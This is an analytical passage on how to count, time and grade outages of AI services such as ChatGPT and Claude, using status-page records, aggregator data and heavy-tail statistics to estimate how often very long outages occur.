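Totals for OpenAI's outages range from 38 to 780, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Aggregator | Outages | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsDown | 780 | February 2021 to spring 2026 | 12 to 13 |
| IsDown | 321 | Latest 12 months of the same period | 27 |
| StatusGator | 318 | From January 2025, probably to July 2026 | About 18 |
| IncidentHub | 38 | Not stated | Unknown |

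IsDown's *OpenAI Outage History* fits the official record reasonably well. Excluding the latest 12 months, it counts 459 outages, or about nine a month, compared with an average of 8.5 a month in the reports that Chu and colleagues collected up to August 2024. For Claude, IsDown says it checks the official status page every few minutes and adds user reports to detect problems early.

StatusGator's *OpenAI Outage History* gives a monthly rate about a third below IsDown's latest one. StatusGator also detects faults itself, including some that operators never acknowledge, which should raise its count. The periods overlap only partly, so the two rates don't contradict each other. Comparing the two services' entries for the same months would show how much of the difference comes from the counting rules.

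IncidentHub's *Is OpenAI Down?* probably covers a very short period. The ten newest of its 38 incidents all date from March 7 to 10, 2026. They include "Codex unresponsive" and "Codex CLI unresponsive" on one day, and two almost identical entries about the support chat the next day. The average resolution time, 5 hours and 14 minutes, equals the only duration shown among the ten, which is for a login fault. One outage of that length in exactly six days would give an uptime of 96.366%, the figure IncidentHub publishes. If IncidentHub calculated it that way, the uptime covers less than a week and counts the login fault as a complete outage.

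### When an incident starts

An incident can start when a fault first affects users, when an alert or a complaint first reaches the operator, or when the operator first posts about it. Public logs always contain the time of the post and sometimes the time when users were first affected. Alert times are usually available only in internal tickets.

The release of a bug, its first effect on customers and the first public notice of it can be days apart. On November 18, 2025, Anthropic released a version of its iOS app with a bug that, from November 24, kept some customers who bought a paid plan through Apple from getting proper access to it. Anthropic first posted about the fault on December 4, according to IsDown's (2025) copy of its posts. IsDown's *iOS Subscription Access Issues* (2025) lists the fault again as an outage that began on December 5 and lasted six days. The best start date for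 a severity estimate is November 24, because the bug had not affected any customers before then.

Most lags are much shorter. In ten incidents between April and November 2026, Anthropic's first post came 7, 10, 12, 16, 17, 20, 46, 109, 146 and 402 minutes after the time it gave for the start of impact. The median lag was about 19 minutes and the mean was 79. The ten are not a random sample, since Anthropic states impact times for only some incidents.

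The lag includes the time it takes for errors to build up until a monitor raises an alert or users complain, for an engineer to confirm the fault, and for someone to write the post. Wide failures tend to get through these steps faster. The lag was 7 minutes for the April 28 failure, which was obvious, and 402 minutes for the Apple sign-up fault, which mainly affected new accounts. Subtracting a standard lag from every start time would therefore overcorrect wide failures and undercorrect narrow ones.

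User reports provide another way to measure the lag, but reliable figures are scarce. One is the 26-minute lag in the ChatGPT outage of April 10, 2024. StatusGator says Anthropic acknowledged four faults in its API 2, 5, 6 and 38 minutes after StatusGator detected them. These figures are plausible, but StatusGator sells early warnings, so it benefits from making operators look slow.

### When an incident ends

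An incident can be counted as ending when the problem is fixed, when users recover, or when the provider closes the log entry. All three times are available for the model errors of November 16. Counting from the start of impact at 07:32 UTC, Anthropic reported a fix after 30 minutes, users recovered after 73, and Anthropic closed the entry after 92.

The period between fix and closure is often the longest part of the record. On May 29, OpenAI reported a mitigation 16 minutes after its first post about a login problem and closed the entry after 105 minutes (*Users may encounter issues logging in or creating an account*, 2026). Chu and colleagues found that checking whether a fix had worked took 68% of the resolution time for ChatGPT and 55% for Claude. Ending every incident at the reported fix would exclude this period, but errors can continue after the fix, as the November 16 errors did for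 43 minutes.

Posts can also lag behind the recovery. In Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026), errors returned to normal at 17:11 UTC on March 11. At 17:19, Anthropic posted that it had identified the problem and was implementing a fix.

Late first posts make an incident look shorter, and late closing posts make it look longer:

time between first and closing post = duration of impact − lag of first post + lag of closing post

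The table applies this to seven incidents from 2026, with times in minutes. The August times come from *Claude Status · History · Incident #6840* (2026) and *Claude Status · History · Incident #6439* (2026), where the monitoring company Pulsetic copies Anthropic's posts.

| Incident | Impact | Lag of first post | Lag of closing post | Time between posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 25, Opus 4.7 | 35 | 12 | 36 | 59 |
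| Jun 18, claude.ai | 45 | 46 | 39 | 38 |
| Aug 14, API and coding tool | 24 | 16 | 80 | 88 |
| Aug 31, coding tool | 141 | 146 | 80 | 75 |
| Nov 12–13, Microsoft 365 connector | 1,477 | 109 | 309 | 1,677 |
| Nov 14, purchases | 89 | 20 | 20 | 89 |
| Nov 16, model errors | 73 | 17 | 19 | 75 |

For the purchases fault, the start and end are each 20 minutes late, so the duration is still right. On August 14, the time between posts is more than three times the duration of the impact. The incidents of June 18 and August 31 had ended before Anthropic first posted. In Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026), the impact ended at 07:40 UTC and the first post followed at 07:41. An engineer who looked for failed requests between the first and last posts would find almost none, and might mistake the incident for a false alarm.

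One entry can also cover services that recover at different times. On April 15, 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) began with a post at 14:53 UTC. The API recovered at about 15:01. (Anthropic gave the time as "8:01 PT / 16:01 UTC", but it posted this at 15:20 UTC, before 16:01, so the Pacific time must be the correct one.) At 15:40, Anthropic reported that claude.ai and its developer platform were down. It closed the entry at 17:42, according to TechRadar's *Claude was down* (2026). A single duration of 2 hours and 49 minutes would be far too long for the API. User reports wouldn't have given a better end time, because complaints on Downdetector fell quickly while TechRadar's journalists still couldn't log in.

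Aggregators may use different end times within one entry. IsDown's entry for an OpenAI sign-in fault that began on March 16, 2026 gives a duration of "about 14 hours" in the heading and 1.1 hours in the summary below it.

### A counting rule

The following rule suits estimates of how often severe outages occur. The one-hour limit is a convention, so the last step tests whether it affects the estimates.

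1. Give each official entry one row, and list all affected services in that row. Never add up the totals of different services.
2. Merge two entries if the operator attributes them to the same fault, or if the same symptom returns in the same service within an hour of recovery. Do not merge entries merely because they overlap.
3. Split an entry if its posts describe unrelated faults.
4. Start the incident when the operator says that it first affected users. If the operator gives no such time, use the first post and mark the start as uncertain.
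5. End the incident when the operator says that users recovered. Otherwise use the closing post and mark the end as uncertain. If services recovered at different times, record an end for each.
6. If a service recovers and fails again within one entry, keep one row and subtract the time when it worked.
7. If an incident is still open when data collection ends, record its duration so far as a minimum.
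8. Repeat the count with limits of 15 minutes and two hours in step 2, and report all three results if they differ noticeably.

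## Grading the severity of an outage

Once each incident has its own row with a start and end time, the row also needs a measure of severity. Status pages and ticket systems already provide easily copied labels such as "major" and "critical", but these only rank incidents, and companies assign them by different rules.

### How status pages set their labels

The incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected up to August 2024 use the same grades as Statuspage, Atlassian's software for running status pages: none, minor, major and critical, plus one for maintenance. According to Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations*, staff set the state of each component and the software works out the incident's grade from the affected components, so staff don't have to choose the grade themselves. The software uses the first rule in this list that fits.

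| States of the affected components | Grade |
|---|---|
| All operational | None |
| All in major outage | Critical |
| All in partial outage | Major |
| At least one in major outage | Major |
| At least one in partial outage | Minor |
| At least one degraded | Minor |
| At least one under maintenance | Maintenance |

Under these rules, an operator who lists every affected component can get milder grades than one who lists only the worst. If a chatbot is in major outage and is the only component listed, the incident is critical. If staff also list the API as degraded, the grade drops to major, even though more of the service is in trouble. Similarly, a partial outage of one component is major on its own but minor if a degraded component is also listed.

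Staff can override the grade from a menu, and readers see the final grade only as a color. OpenAI's older entries, such as *Increased latency affecting both ChatGPT and APIs* (2024), don't state the grade in their text, so a program that saves only the text loses the grade.

The grade can also stay too high after a service partly recovers. In an unresolved bug report, Atlassian describes an incident whose component improves from major outage to degraded performance, while the grade stays at critical until someone changes it by hand. A critical grade may therefore describe only the worst few minutes of a long, mostly mild incident. The documented rules also can't fully explain the published grades. They would grade every resolved incident "none" if applied literally, because its components are operational again by then, but only 14% of OpenAI's reports and 31% of Anthropic's have that grade.

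OpenAI's current page uses the labels "Degraded performance", "Partial outage" and "Full outage", as does incident.io, a competing product. According to the staff handbook of the software company GitLab (2025), a GitLab employee publishing an incident on incident.io picks a level for each affected component: degraded if it works below its usual standard, a partial outage if significant parts of it don't work, and a full outage if it is down entirely. OpenAI's staff may define the levels differently.

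The change of layout also means that the labels can't be treated as one continuous series. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in some ChatGPT services* (2023), which lasted 101 minutes according to its posts, is now labeled "Degraded performance". Statuspage uses that label for the state of a component, never for the grade of an incident. OpenAI must have converted or reassigned the labels of old incidents, so a shift in the mix of labels around the changeover may not reflect any change in the service.

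### What the scales combine

Severity scales combine four properties of an outage in varying proportions. *Reach* is the share of users affected, *depth* is the share of their requests that fail, *duration* is how long the outage lasts, and *urgency* is how soon someone has to act.

Companies define even the term "partial outage" differently. In Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, a major outage affects everyone who uses a component and a partial one affects only some of them. GitLab instead defines the term by how much of the component works. One company may therefore report a partial outage when a component fails completely for a few users, and another when everybody loses one feature.

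Internal severity scales also reflect how urgently staff need to respond. In its own operations, Atlassian reserves severity 1 for critical incidents. These include data loss and security breaches as well as services that are down for all customers, so a count of severity 1 incidents would not be a count of outages. Atlassian aims to start investigating severity 1 and 2 incidents within 15 minutes of paging the response team. Severity 3 incidents are a priority for local business hours, so the label affects how long an incident lasts.

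Microsoft grades incidents from 0 (worst) to 4. It also uses the label 2.5 for incidents that were as serious as a 2 and that engineers resolved during business hours. Of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 129 had severity 2 and 27 had severity 2.5. Treating the labels as numbers would understate the impact of those 27, so an analyst interested in impact should recode them as 2.

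Monitors assign some severity labels before anyone knows how the incident will develop. Chen and colleagues show one that opens a high-severity incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. With steady traffic, a complete failure reaches that threshold after 2.4 minutes. An hour in which 5% of calls fail therefore gets the same initial label as an hour in which all of them fail.

| Scale | Reach | Depth | Duration | Urgency |
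|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statuspage incident grade | Users and components affected | Roughly: slow or down | No | No |
| GitLab's component levels | Not explicitly | Yes | No | No |
| Atlassian's internal severity | Yes | Yes | No | Label sets response time |
| Microsoft's 0 to 4 | Yes, with no published threshold | No published threshold | Not stated | The 2.5 label |

It is unclear how consistently engineers apply such scales. The agreement scores of about 0.9 in the two Microsoft studies cover only the researchers' own labels for symptoms, causes and mitigations. Both groups of researchers took severity from the tickets unchanged. A company could test its own scale by having two engineers regrade a sample of old tickets without seeing the original grade. Because the grades are ordered, the agreement score should penalize a disagreement between 0 and 4 more than one between 2 and 3.

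### Critical incidents at three companies

Reports up to August 2024 can be compared across companies that, at least on paper, used the same grades. Chu and colleagues give these counts.

| Grade | OpenAI | Anthropic | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 46 (13%) | 5 (4%) | 19 (53%) |
| Major | 125 (34%) | 43 (30%) | 11 (31%) |
| Minor | 141 (39%) | 48 (34%) | 4 (11%) |
| None | 52 (14%) | 44 (31%) | 2 (6%) |
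| Maintenance | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Total | 365 | 141 | 36 |

The grading rules may explain much of the gap in the top row, where Character.AI looks by far the least reliable of the three and Anthropic the most. Character.AI appears in the dataset as a single service. When an incident lists only one component, a major outage always makes it critical, because no second component can lower the grade. Consistent with this, Character.AI's outage calendar has 17 major outages, close to its 19 critical reports. At Anthropic, by the corrected figures, more than half of the incidents affected all three services. Such an incident became critical automatically only if all three were in major outage.

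The shares also depend on how many minor faults each company chose to publish. If Character.AI had published another 100, its critical share would have fallen from 53% to 14% without any change in the service. Counting critical incidents per month avoids this problem, and gives about 1.9 for Character.AI, 1.1 for OpenAI and 0.3 for Anthropic. But these rates still depend on the component rule and any overrides by staff, and they are not adjusted for OpenAI running four services or having far more users than in 2021.

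Labels are more useful for tracking one company over a period when its list of components and its posting habits stayed the same. Even then, it is worth reading the entries behind a rise in critical incidents before concluding that the service got worse.

### Downtime minutes and the 0.3 weight

The uptime percentages on status pages come from the same component states. Statuspage first calculates scaled minutes of downtime:

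T = major + 0.3 × partial

Here "major" and "partial" are the minutes a component spent in each state. Uptime is the rest of the period as a percentage. The weight of 0.3 applies to every partial outage, whether it affected 2% of users or 90%, and Atlassian doesn't let customers change it.

Anthropic's API shows how much the weight affects scaled downtime. In the 14 months to August 2024, the API had 25 outages lasting 1,675 minutes in total, and Anthropic classed all of them as partial. With partial outages weighted at 0.3, the scaled downtime is 0.3 × 1,675 = 502.5 minutes, which Chu and colleagues give as 502. Had Anthropic classed the same outages as major, the figure would have been 1,675, or 3.3 times as high. An hour-long outage counts as 60 minutes if staff class it as major, 18 if they class it as partial, and zero if they class it as "degraded performance".

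The factor of 3.3 between partial and major outages is large enough to reverse a comparison. OpenAI's API had about 78 scaled minutes of downtime a month, and Anthropic's had about 36. If Anthropic's outages were reclassified as major, its API would have had about 120, roughly 50% more than OpenAI's. Unless both companies used about the same threshold for a major outage, the published figures don't support the claim that Anthropic's API was down less.

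The published totals can also be used to check other weights. Since total minutes are major plus partial, the major minutes equal (scaled − 0.3 × total) / 0.7. ChatGPT had 5,185 total minutes and 2,744 scaled minutes, which gives about 1,698 major minutes, or 33% of the total. Claude had 3,017 total and 983 scaled, which gives about 111 major minutes, or 4%. The table shows monthly downtime under three weights for partial outages.

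| Weight of a partial outage | ChatGPT, minutes a month | Claude, minutes a month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 144 | 70 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 112 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 273 | 216 | 1.3 |

ChatGPT has more downtime in every row, whichever weight is used, but the size of the difference depends on the weight. Most of the apparent twofold difference comes from how rarely Anthropic used the "major" state.

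The weight is a convention, not derived from measurements of affected users. GitHub publishes weights of 100% for major outages, 30% for partial outages and zero for degraded performance, and calls this the industry standard. Openstatus, another status-page product, counts partial outages at 50% and gives full weight to older reports that lack an impact level. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic displays a weight beside its uptime. Anthropic's page has Statuspage's component states and 90-day bars, so its weight is probably 30%. The weight for OpenAI's current page could be 30%, 100% or something between.

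Recorded downtime can also change later. Statuspage lets staff edit the minutes recorded for any day, which is useful when someone forgot to update the page or left an incident open for days after the fault ended. But Atlassian also recommends the uptime display as a sales tool, which gives companies a motive to correct overstated downtime more diligently than understated downtime. There is no sign that the AI companies have done this, but an analyst should save dated copies of the calendar.

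### Published uptime in 2026

On September 4, 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* recorded 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT, 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs, 99.4% for claude.ai and 99.5% for Anthropic's API. The article converts the chatbots' figures into about 467 minutes without service for ChatGPT and 778 for claude.ai. This conversion is correct only if all the outages were full. If they were all partial, and each minute counted as 0.3 minutes of downtime, they lasted more than three times as long.

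The table gives both extremes for these figures and for earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, treating each period as 90 days.

| Service | End of period | Uptime | Hours, if all full outage | Hours, if all partial at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| ChatGPT | September 4, 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 | 25.9 |
| OpenAI APIs | September 4, 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
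| claude.ai | June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 | 85.0 |
| claude.ai | August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 | 46.1 |
| claude.ai | September 4, 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 | 43.2 |
| Anthropic API | September 4, 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 | 36.0 |

A single downtime reading is weak evidence of long-term reliability. Anthropic reported almost twice as much downtime for claude.ai in June as in late August, and the 90-day windows behind those two figures share only 13 days. ChatGPT's downtime roughly quadrupled between March and September.

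A service can show 100% uptime even when it has had errors. On September 3, OpenAI logged nearly two hours of elevated errors that affected four components of Codex, its coding tool. A day later, Notebookcheck found Codex's uptime at 100% for the previous 90 days. The most likely explanation is that staff marked those components as degraded, which doesn't count as downtime.

Averaging over components can also hide how severe an outage is. In March, OpenAI gave one uptime figure for the 12 components of ChatGPT. Suppose one component fails completely for two hours while the others keep working. The group has 10 minutes of downtime if its figure is the average of its components, but 120 minutes if it counts as down whenever any component is down. Statuspage displays an average for a collapsed group, but OpenAI doesn't state which rule it uses.

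### Why long incidents are often minor ones

Duration doesn't rise steadily with severity at Microsoft, although it looks like the more objective measure because it uses neither the labels nor the weight. High-severity incidents took longer to mitigate than medium-severity ones, as Chen and colleagues expected, but the low-severity incidents that engineers left waiting took the longest.

Incidents near the top of the scale can also take a long time to mitigate. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied took more than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and in May a quarter took more than about 49 hours. These were all severity 2 or 2.5, yet 96% of the incidents in the study affected a single endpoint, which is very different from losing the whole platform for the same length of time.

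The public record has the same pattern. Of the incidents that Anthropic closed between November 3 and 16, 2026, the longest was a 66-hour fault in signing up with Apple. It mainly affected new users, who could sign up with Google or an email address instead. The Microsoft 365 connector was second, with more than 24 hours of errors. The failure that hit claude.ai, the API and the coding tool together was only third, at about two and a half hours. A curve fitted to the longest durations in this log would describe how long Anthropic tolerates faults in side features. Dropping minor incidents first would help, but choosing which to drop would depend on the labels.

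### User-minutes lost

A measure of severity should include reach, depth and duration and allow addition across incidents. A simple one is

user-minutes lost = users affected × share of their requests that fail × minutes

This example uses two invented outages of a service with one million active users. In the narrow outage, every request from 2% of users fails for 180 minutes. In the total outage, every request fails for 20 minutes.

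| Measure | Narrow outage | Total outage | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 180 | 20 | Narrow, by a factor of 9 |
| Scaled minutes (weight 0.3) | 54 | 20 | Narrow, by a factor of 2.7 |
| User-minutes lost | 3.6 million | 20 million | Total, by a factor of 5.6 |

The order reverses because a weight of 0.3 is equivalent to assuming that the narrow outage stopped 30% of all use, fifteen times the true share. For a partial outage that stopped 90% of use, the same weight would give only a third of the true loss.

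The middle term of the formula covers only the requests of affected users. If a tenth of users lose the service completely, a tenth of all requests fail. Multiplying these two fractions would put the loss at 1% of the service instead of the correct 10%. Someone who knows only the overall failure rate should multiply it by all active users.

Reach and depth usually change during an outage, so the calculation should treat each short interval separately and add the results. Suppose every request fails for 10 minutes, then a tenth of requests fail for another 50 minutes while the service recovers. The loss is equivalent to 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 15 minutes of total outage. Multiplying the worst failure rate by the full hour would give 60 minutes.

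An engineer with access to performance data can count failed requests directly. Ranganathan and colleagues describe a similar measure, the percentage of valid requests that succeed, excluding errors on the customer's side. A count of failed requests needs two corrections before it can measure lost use. First, programs that retry automatically can turn one lost answer into several failed requests. Second, when users can't log in, as in Anthropic's two-hour authentication failure on November 13, many requests never reach a model. The number missing can be estimated from traffic at the same hour in earlier weeks. Requests that finish too slowly to be useful should also count as failures, with a time limit set in advance.

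Counting user-minutes involves a value judgment, because it treats one minute lost by 60 people as equal to an hour lost by one. Many users won't notice a lost minute, but losing an hour can make someone miss a deadline. A company that serves thousands of people through the API may also count as one user. An analyst can report large customers separately or give long interruptions more weight, as long as the same rule applies to every incident. User-minutes measure only lost service, so data loss, breaches and the legal thresholds for serious harm need their own scales.

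### Putting bounds on what companies don't publish

Outsiders can usually find out how many minutes an outage lasted, but not how many users were active at the time, what share of them were affected or what share of requests failed. For example, OpenAI's *Degraded Performance with Data Analysis* (2025) includes a label, one affected component and posts spanning 51 minutes, but no figures for users or requests.

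Dividing user-minutes by the number of active users gives the equivalent minutes of total outage. This equals reach × depth × minutes, with reach as a share of active users, so it can be calculated without knowing how many active users there are. It is enough to compare incidents within one service, though it ignores whether they happened at a busy hour. An incident's duration is the upper bound on its equivalent minutes.

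The wording of a post sometimes narrows the range of possible depths. During the connector fault of November 12, Anthropic wrote that the affected tools were failing for "most requests", so depth was above one-half at that point. Anthropic described a fault on August 12 as "slightly elevated errors", which suggests a low depth but gives no number.

Where reach is unknown, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change a ranking. The connector fault lasted 1,477 minutes, so it would match a one-hour total outage only if it stopped 60 / 1,477, or about 4%, of all use of the service. If fewer than 4% of active users depended on the connector, the day-long fault was less severe. The Apple sign-up fault lasted 3,962 minutes and would exceed the largest possible loss from the four-minute overload that Anthropic posted on November 10 if its reach were only about 0.1%, which makes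 that ranking much harder to settle from outside the company.

Counts of user reports can help compare outages of the same service, but not outages of different services. On September 3, Downdetector reports about ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States, according to Notebookcheck. If another ChatGPT outage at a similar hour peaked at 7,000 reports, it probably affected fewer users, perhaps around a fifth as many. This estimate assumes that users were equally likely to report a problem both times, but news coverage alone could change how likely they were to do so.

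For a partial outage with no such clues, the analyst should record a range. If reach times depth is between 1% and 100%, a two-hour partial outage equals between 1.2 and 120 minutes of total outage, or 36 minutes at the conventional weight. Minutes in a full outage can have a weight of 1 if the label is believable. The analyst should then rank the incidents at the low, middle and high values, and also with some partial outages set low and others high, because their true weights may differ. An incident that stays among the ten worst in every ranking is a safe choice for studying severe outages. The analyst should mark any incident that enters the list only when every partial outage counts in full.

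## Estimating how often very long outages occur

An analyst can estimate how often outages longer than any in the log will occur by fitting a curve to the longest recorded incidents and extending it. The curve describes the survival function S(x), the share of incidents whose severity exceeds x. User-minutes lost is the better measure of severity for analysts with internal data, but outsiders usually have only durations, so x below is duration in hours.

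### From a plot to a tail index

The first step is to plot the log. The analyst sorts the n incidents from longest to shortest and plots the i-th longest at the height i/n, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Under a power law, S(x) = Cx^(−α), where C is a constant and α is the tail index. Taking logarithms gives

ln S(x) = ln C − α ln x

which is a straight line with slope −α. An exponential curve bends downward sharply on these axes, and a lognormal bends gently. In most logs the points form a line, if at all, only beyond some threshold u.

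Two points are enough for a rough estimate of α. If a and b are two durations, with b the longer,

α = ln(S(a)/S(b)) / ln(b/a)

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) warn in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that drawing a line through all the points by least squares can give badly wrong answers. The points aren't independent, because the height of each one includes every longer incident.

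The Hill estimator avoids this by using each duration once:

α̂ = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₖ/u)]

Here α̂ is the estimate of α, k is the number of incidents longer than u, and x₁ to xₖ are their durations. Hill's original version sets u to the (k+1)th longest duration. Under a power law, the chance that ln(x/u) exceeds t is e^(−αt). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the formula estimates α as one divided by their average. The standard error is about α/√k if the incidents are independent.

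Of the ten invented outages from the beginning, four lasted longer than 40 minutes (55, 80, 144 and 600 minutes). The natural logarithms of their ratios to 40 are 0.32, 0.69, 1.28 and 2.71, which add up to 5.0. The estimated tail index is 4/5.0 = 0.8, with a standard error of 0.8/√4 = 0.4. Four outages are too few to distinguish a tail index of 0.4 from one of 1.2.

### The Hill estimator on a hundred OpenAI incidents

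The aggregator Pingoru gives a duration for each OpenAI incident it copies. The sample here is 100 incidents over about 96 days, with 75 from July 27 to October 6, 2026 and 25 from October 22 to November 14. The median duration is 1.5 hours and the mean is 5.2 hours. Thirty-six incidents lasted over 3 hours, nine over 10 and four over 24. Those four account for 43% of the total duration of all 100 incidents.

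The end times need checking before anyone fits a curve to the outage durations. OpenAI closed its broad outage of September 29 after 5 hours and 21 minutes, but added a second "resolved" post on October 6. Pingoru uses the first post as the end time, while a program that used the last one would record 158 hours and make this the longest incident in the sample. Pingoru may also understate the length of an October 5 fault in Codex Cloud, which it ends after six hours, although OpenAI's closing post came more than 14 hours after the start.

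The Hill estimates depend on the threshold.

| Threshold u | Incidents above it (k) | α̂ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 3 hours | 36 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| 6 hours | 19 | 1.19 | 0.27 |
| 10 hours | 9 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

A low threshold includes ordinary incidents that don't follow the tail's pattern, while a high one leaves too few incidents for a reliable estimate. Analysts often compromise by using the lowest threshold above which the estimate stays stable, which is about 3 hours in this sample. Clauset and colleagues automate the choice by taking the threshold that gives the closest fit between the curve and the data. With either method, the analyst should also report estimates for neighboring thresholds.

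A tail index α near 1 is awkward because the mean duration becomes infinite at 1. Under a power law with α above 1, incidents longer than u last αu/(α − 1) on average. That is 3u when α is 1.5 and 11u when α is 1.1, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. When α is exactly 1, the number of incidents halves each time the duration doubles. Incidents of 10 to 20 hours then add as many hours in total as those of 20 to 40 or 40 to 80, so the total keeps growing without limit as longer incidents are included.

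Every real outage ends, so the true mean duration is finite. But if α is 1 or less, the average duration in a log depends mostly on the longest incident and tends to rise as the log gets longer. A downtime budget based on last year's average would then probably be too small. The estimate for OpenAI's incidents, 1.02 ± 0.17, is too uncertain to show whether α is above 1.

### Three curves, one set of incidents

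The Hill estimator assumes that the tail is a power law. The generalised Pareto distribution assumes less. It describes how far incidents run past the threshold, and the share of them that last more than y hours beyond u is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ is in hours, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the curve approaches a power law with α = 1/ξ, so a ξ of 1 or more implies an infinite mean. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no incident can last longer than u + σ/|ξ|. The formula is used because it closely approximates the part of most common distributions above a high enough threshold.

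To fit the curve, the analyst finds the σ and ξ that maximise the log-likelihood

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × [ln(1 + ξy₁/σ) + … + ln(1 + ξyₖ/σ)]

where y₁ to yₖ are the durations minus u. Standard statistical software does this. For the 36 incidents over 3 hours, the best values are σ ≈ 4.0 hours and ξ ≈ 0.65, which corresponds to an α of about 1.5. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.28 here. The 95% range for ξ therefore runs from about 0.1, close to an exponential, to about 1.2, well into infinite means.

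Clauset and colleagues advise comparing any power law with alternatives such as the lognormal, because a plot that looks straight is weak evidence for a power law. Fitting a lognormal requires only the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the durations. For all 100 incidents, measured in hours, these are 0.56 and 1.46. The table compares the number of incidents that each curve predicts in 96 days with the actual number.

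| Longer than | Actual | Power law (α = 1.02) | Generalised Pareto | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 11.6 |
| 24 hours | 4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 100 hours | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 720 hours (30 days) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

All three curves fit the logged incidents. Their log-likelihoods for the 36 incidents over 3 hours differ by less than one unit, which is too little to choose between them. Their estimates for incidents of 30 days or more should be reported together because they differ widely: about one every two years under the power law, one every 11 years under the generalised Pareto, and one every 140 years under the lognormal.

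### OpenAI's reports from 2021 to 2024

An analyst who doesn't have individual durations can still calculate slopes from published shares of incidents. Chu and colleagues report that 74.25% of OpenAI's incidents up to August 2024 ended within 3 hours, 92.34% ended within 10 hours, and 6.03% lasted over a day.

| Longer than | Share | α up to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 25.75% | 1.01 |
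| 10 hours | 7.66% | 0.27 |
| 24 hours | 6.03% | – |

The line's slope changes sharply at 10 hours. By these shares, about 28 of OpenAI's 365 reports would be over 10 hours. Extending the first slope to 100 hours multiplies 28 by 10^(−1.01), which predicts about 3 incidents over 100 hours in the same period. Extending the second multiplies it by 10^(−0.27), which predicts about 15. The fivefold difference comes entirely from which pair of points sets the slope.

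The published averages rule out the larger prediction. The shares match whole numbers out of 431 rather than 365, namely 111, 33 and 26. Chu and colleagues' percentages for individual services imply 227 rows for the API, 141 for ChatGPT, 31 for DALL·E and 32 for the Playground, which also add up to 431. The durations evidently have one row for each affected service, as Anthropic's do. Weighting the four mean times to resolve by these rows gives 2.98 hours overall, or about 1,283 hours in total. (The same calculation for Anthropic gives the published 2.70 hours.)

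If every row lasted only the shortest time that the published breakdown allows, the total would be about 1,046 hours. That leaves 237 hours to distribute among the rows. A row that lasted over 100 hours instead of 24 would use more than 76 of them, so at most three rows can be that long, and all three could describe one incident.

### Why the slope changes at 10 hours

The kink is unlikely to be due to chance. If the slope of 1.0 had continued, about 14 of the 33 rows over 10 hours would have exceeded 24 hours, but 26 did. One long incident can add several rows, which weakens this comparison, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

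Missing durations may explain part of the kink. By Chu and colleagues' breakdown, about 13 of the 431 rows have only a "resolved" post and so no measurable duration. If the calculation treated every row not known to have ended within a day as longer, half of the 26 rows counted as longer than a day would be rows of unknown length. This would also explain why the published shares are hard to reconcile with the published means for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those 13 rows, the slopes would be 1.3 and 0.5, which is a smaller kink.

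The other likely cause is that the log mixes many real outages with a small group of minor faults that stay open for a long time. Engineers work on a real outage until it ends, so few last a day. A minor fault can stay open over a weekend, or until another company fixes its own software. The outages would then determine the slope at a few hours, and the slow faults would determine it beyond a day. The slopes on the two sides of 10 hours would be nearly equal, at 1.9 and 1.7, only after removing about 24 of the 26 day-long rows. Removing them would also reduce the expected number of rows over 100 hours to about 0.14.

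The outage calendar supports this explanation. It records 292 hours (17,533 minutes) of partial or major outage for OpenAI's four services, but the 26 day-long rows cover at least 624 hours. Even if no shorter incident involved any downtime, at most 12 of the 26 rows could have been outages from start to finish, because 13 would require at least 312 hours.

Chu and colleagues' open dataset, *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024), allows a direct test because it has raw and cleaned files for both series. The analyst would keep one row per incident, drop incidents with a single post, and look up each remaining incident longer than 10 hours in the calendar. If the mixture explains the kink, most of the day-long incidents should fall on days with little or no downtime, and the slope for the other incidents should stay roughly constant.

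### Long incidents in 2026

The four day-long incidents in the 2026 sample fit the same explanation. The longest, at 93 hours, was a payment problem with some American business Mastercards. The others were delayed cost data (56 hours), errors in Pages, a ChatGPT feature (45 hours), and a problem with the Microsoft 365 connector (30 hours). None stopped ChatGPT conversations or the main text API for everyone. OpenAI reported a mitigation of the card problem in less than seven hours and spent the other 87 monitoring it. In all four incidents, OpenAI first reported a mitigation or recovery within 22 hours, though the cost data was still delayed after that report.

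The September 29 outage, which affected ChatGPT, Codex and the API, had the most components listed (32) but was only the 23rd longest incident in the sample. Pingoru labels it "Minor", like 95 of the other 99 incidents, so the label can't separate outages from slow faults.

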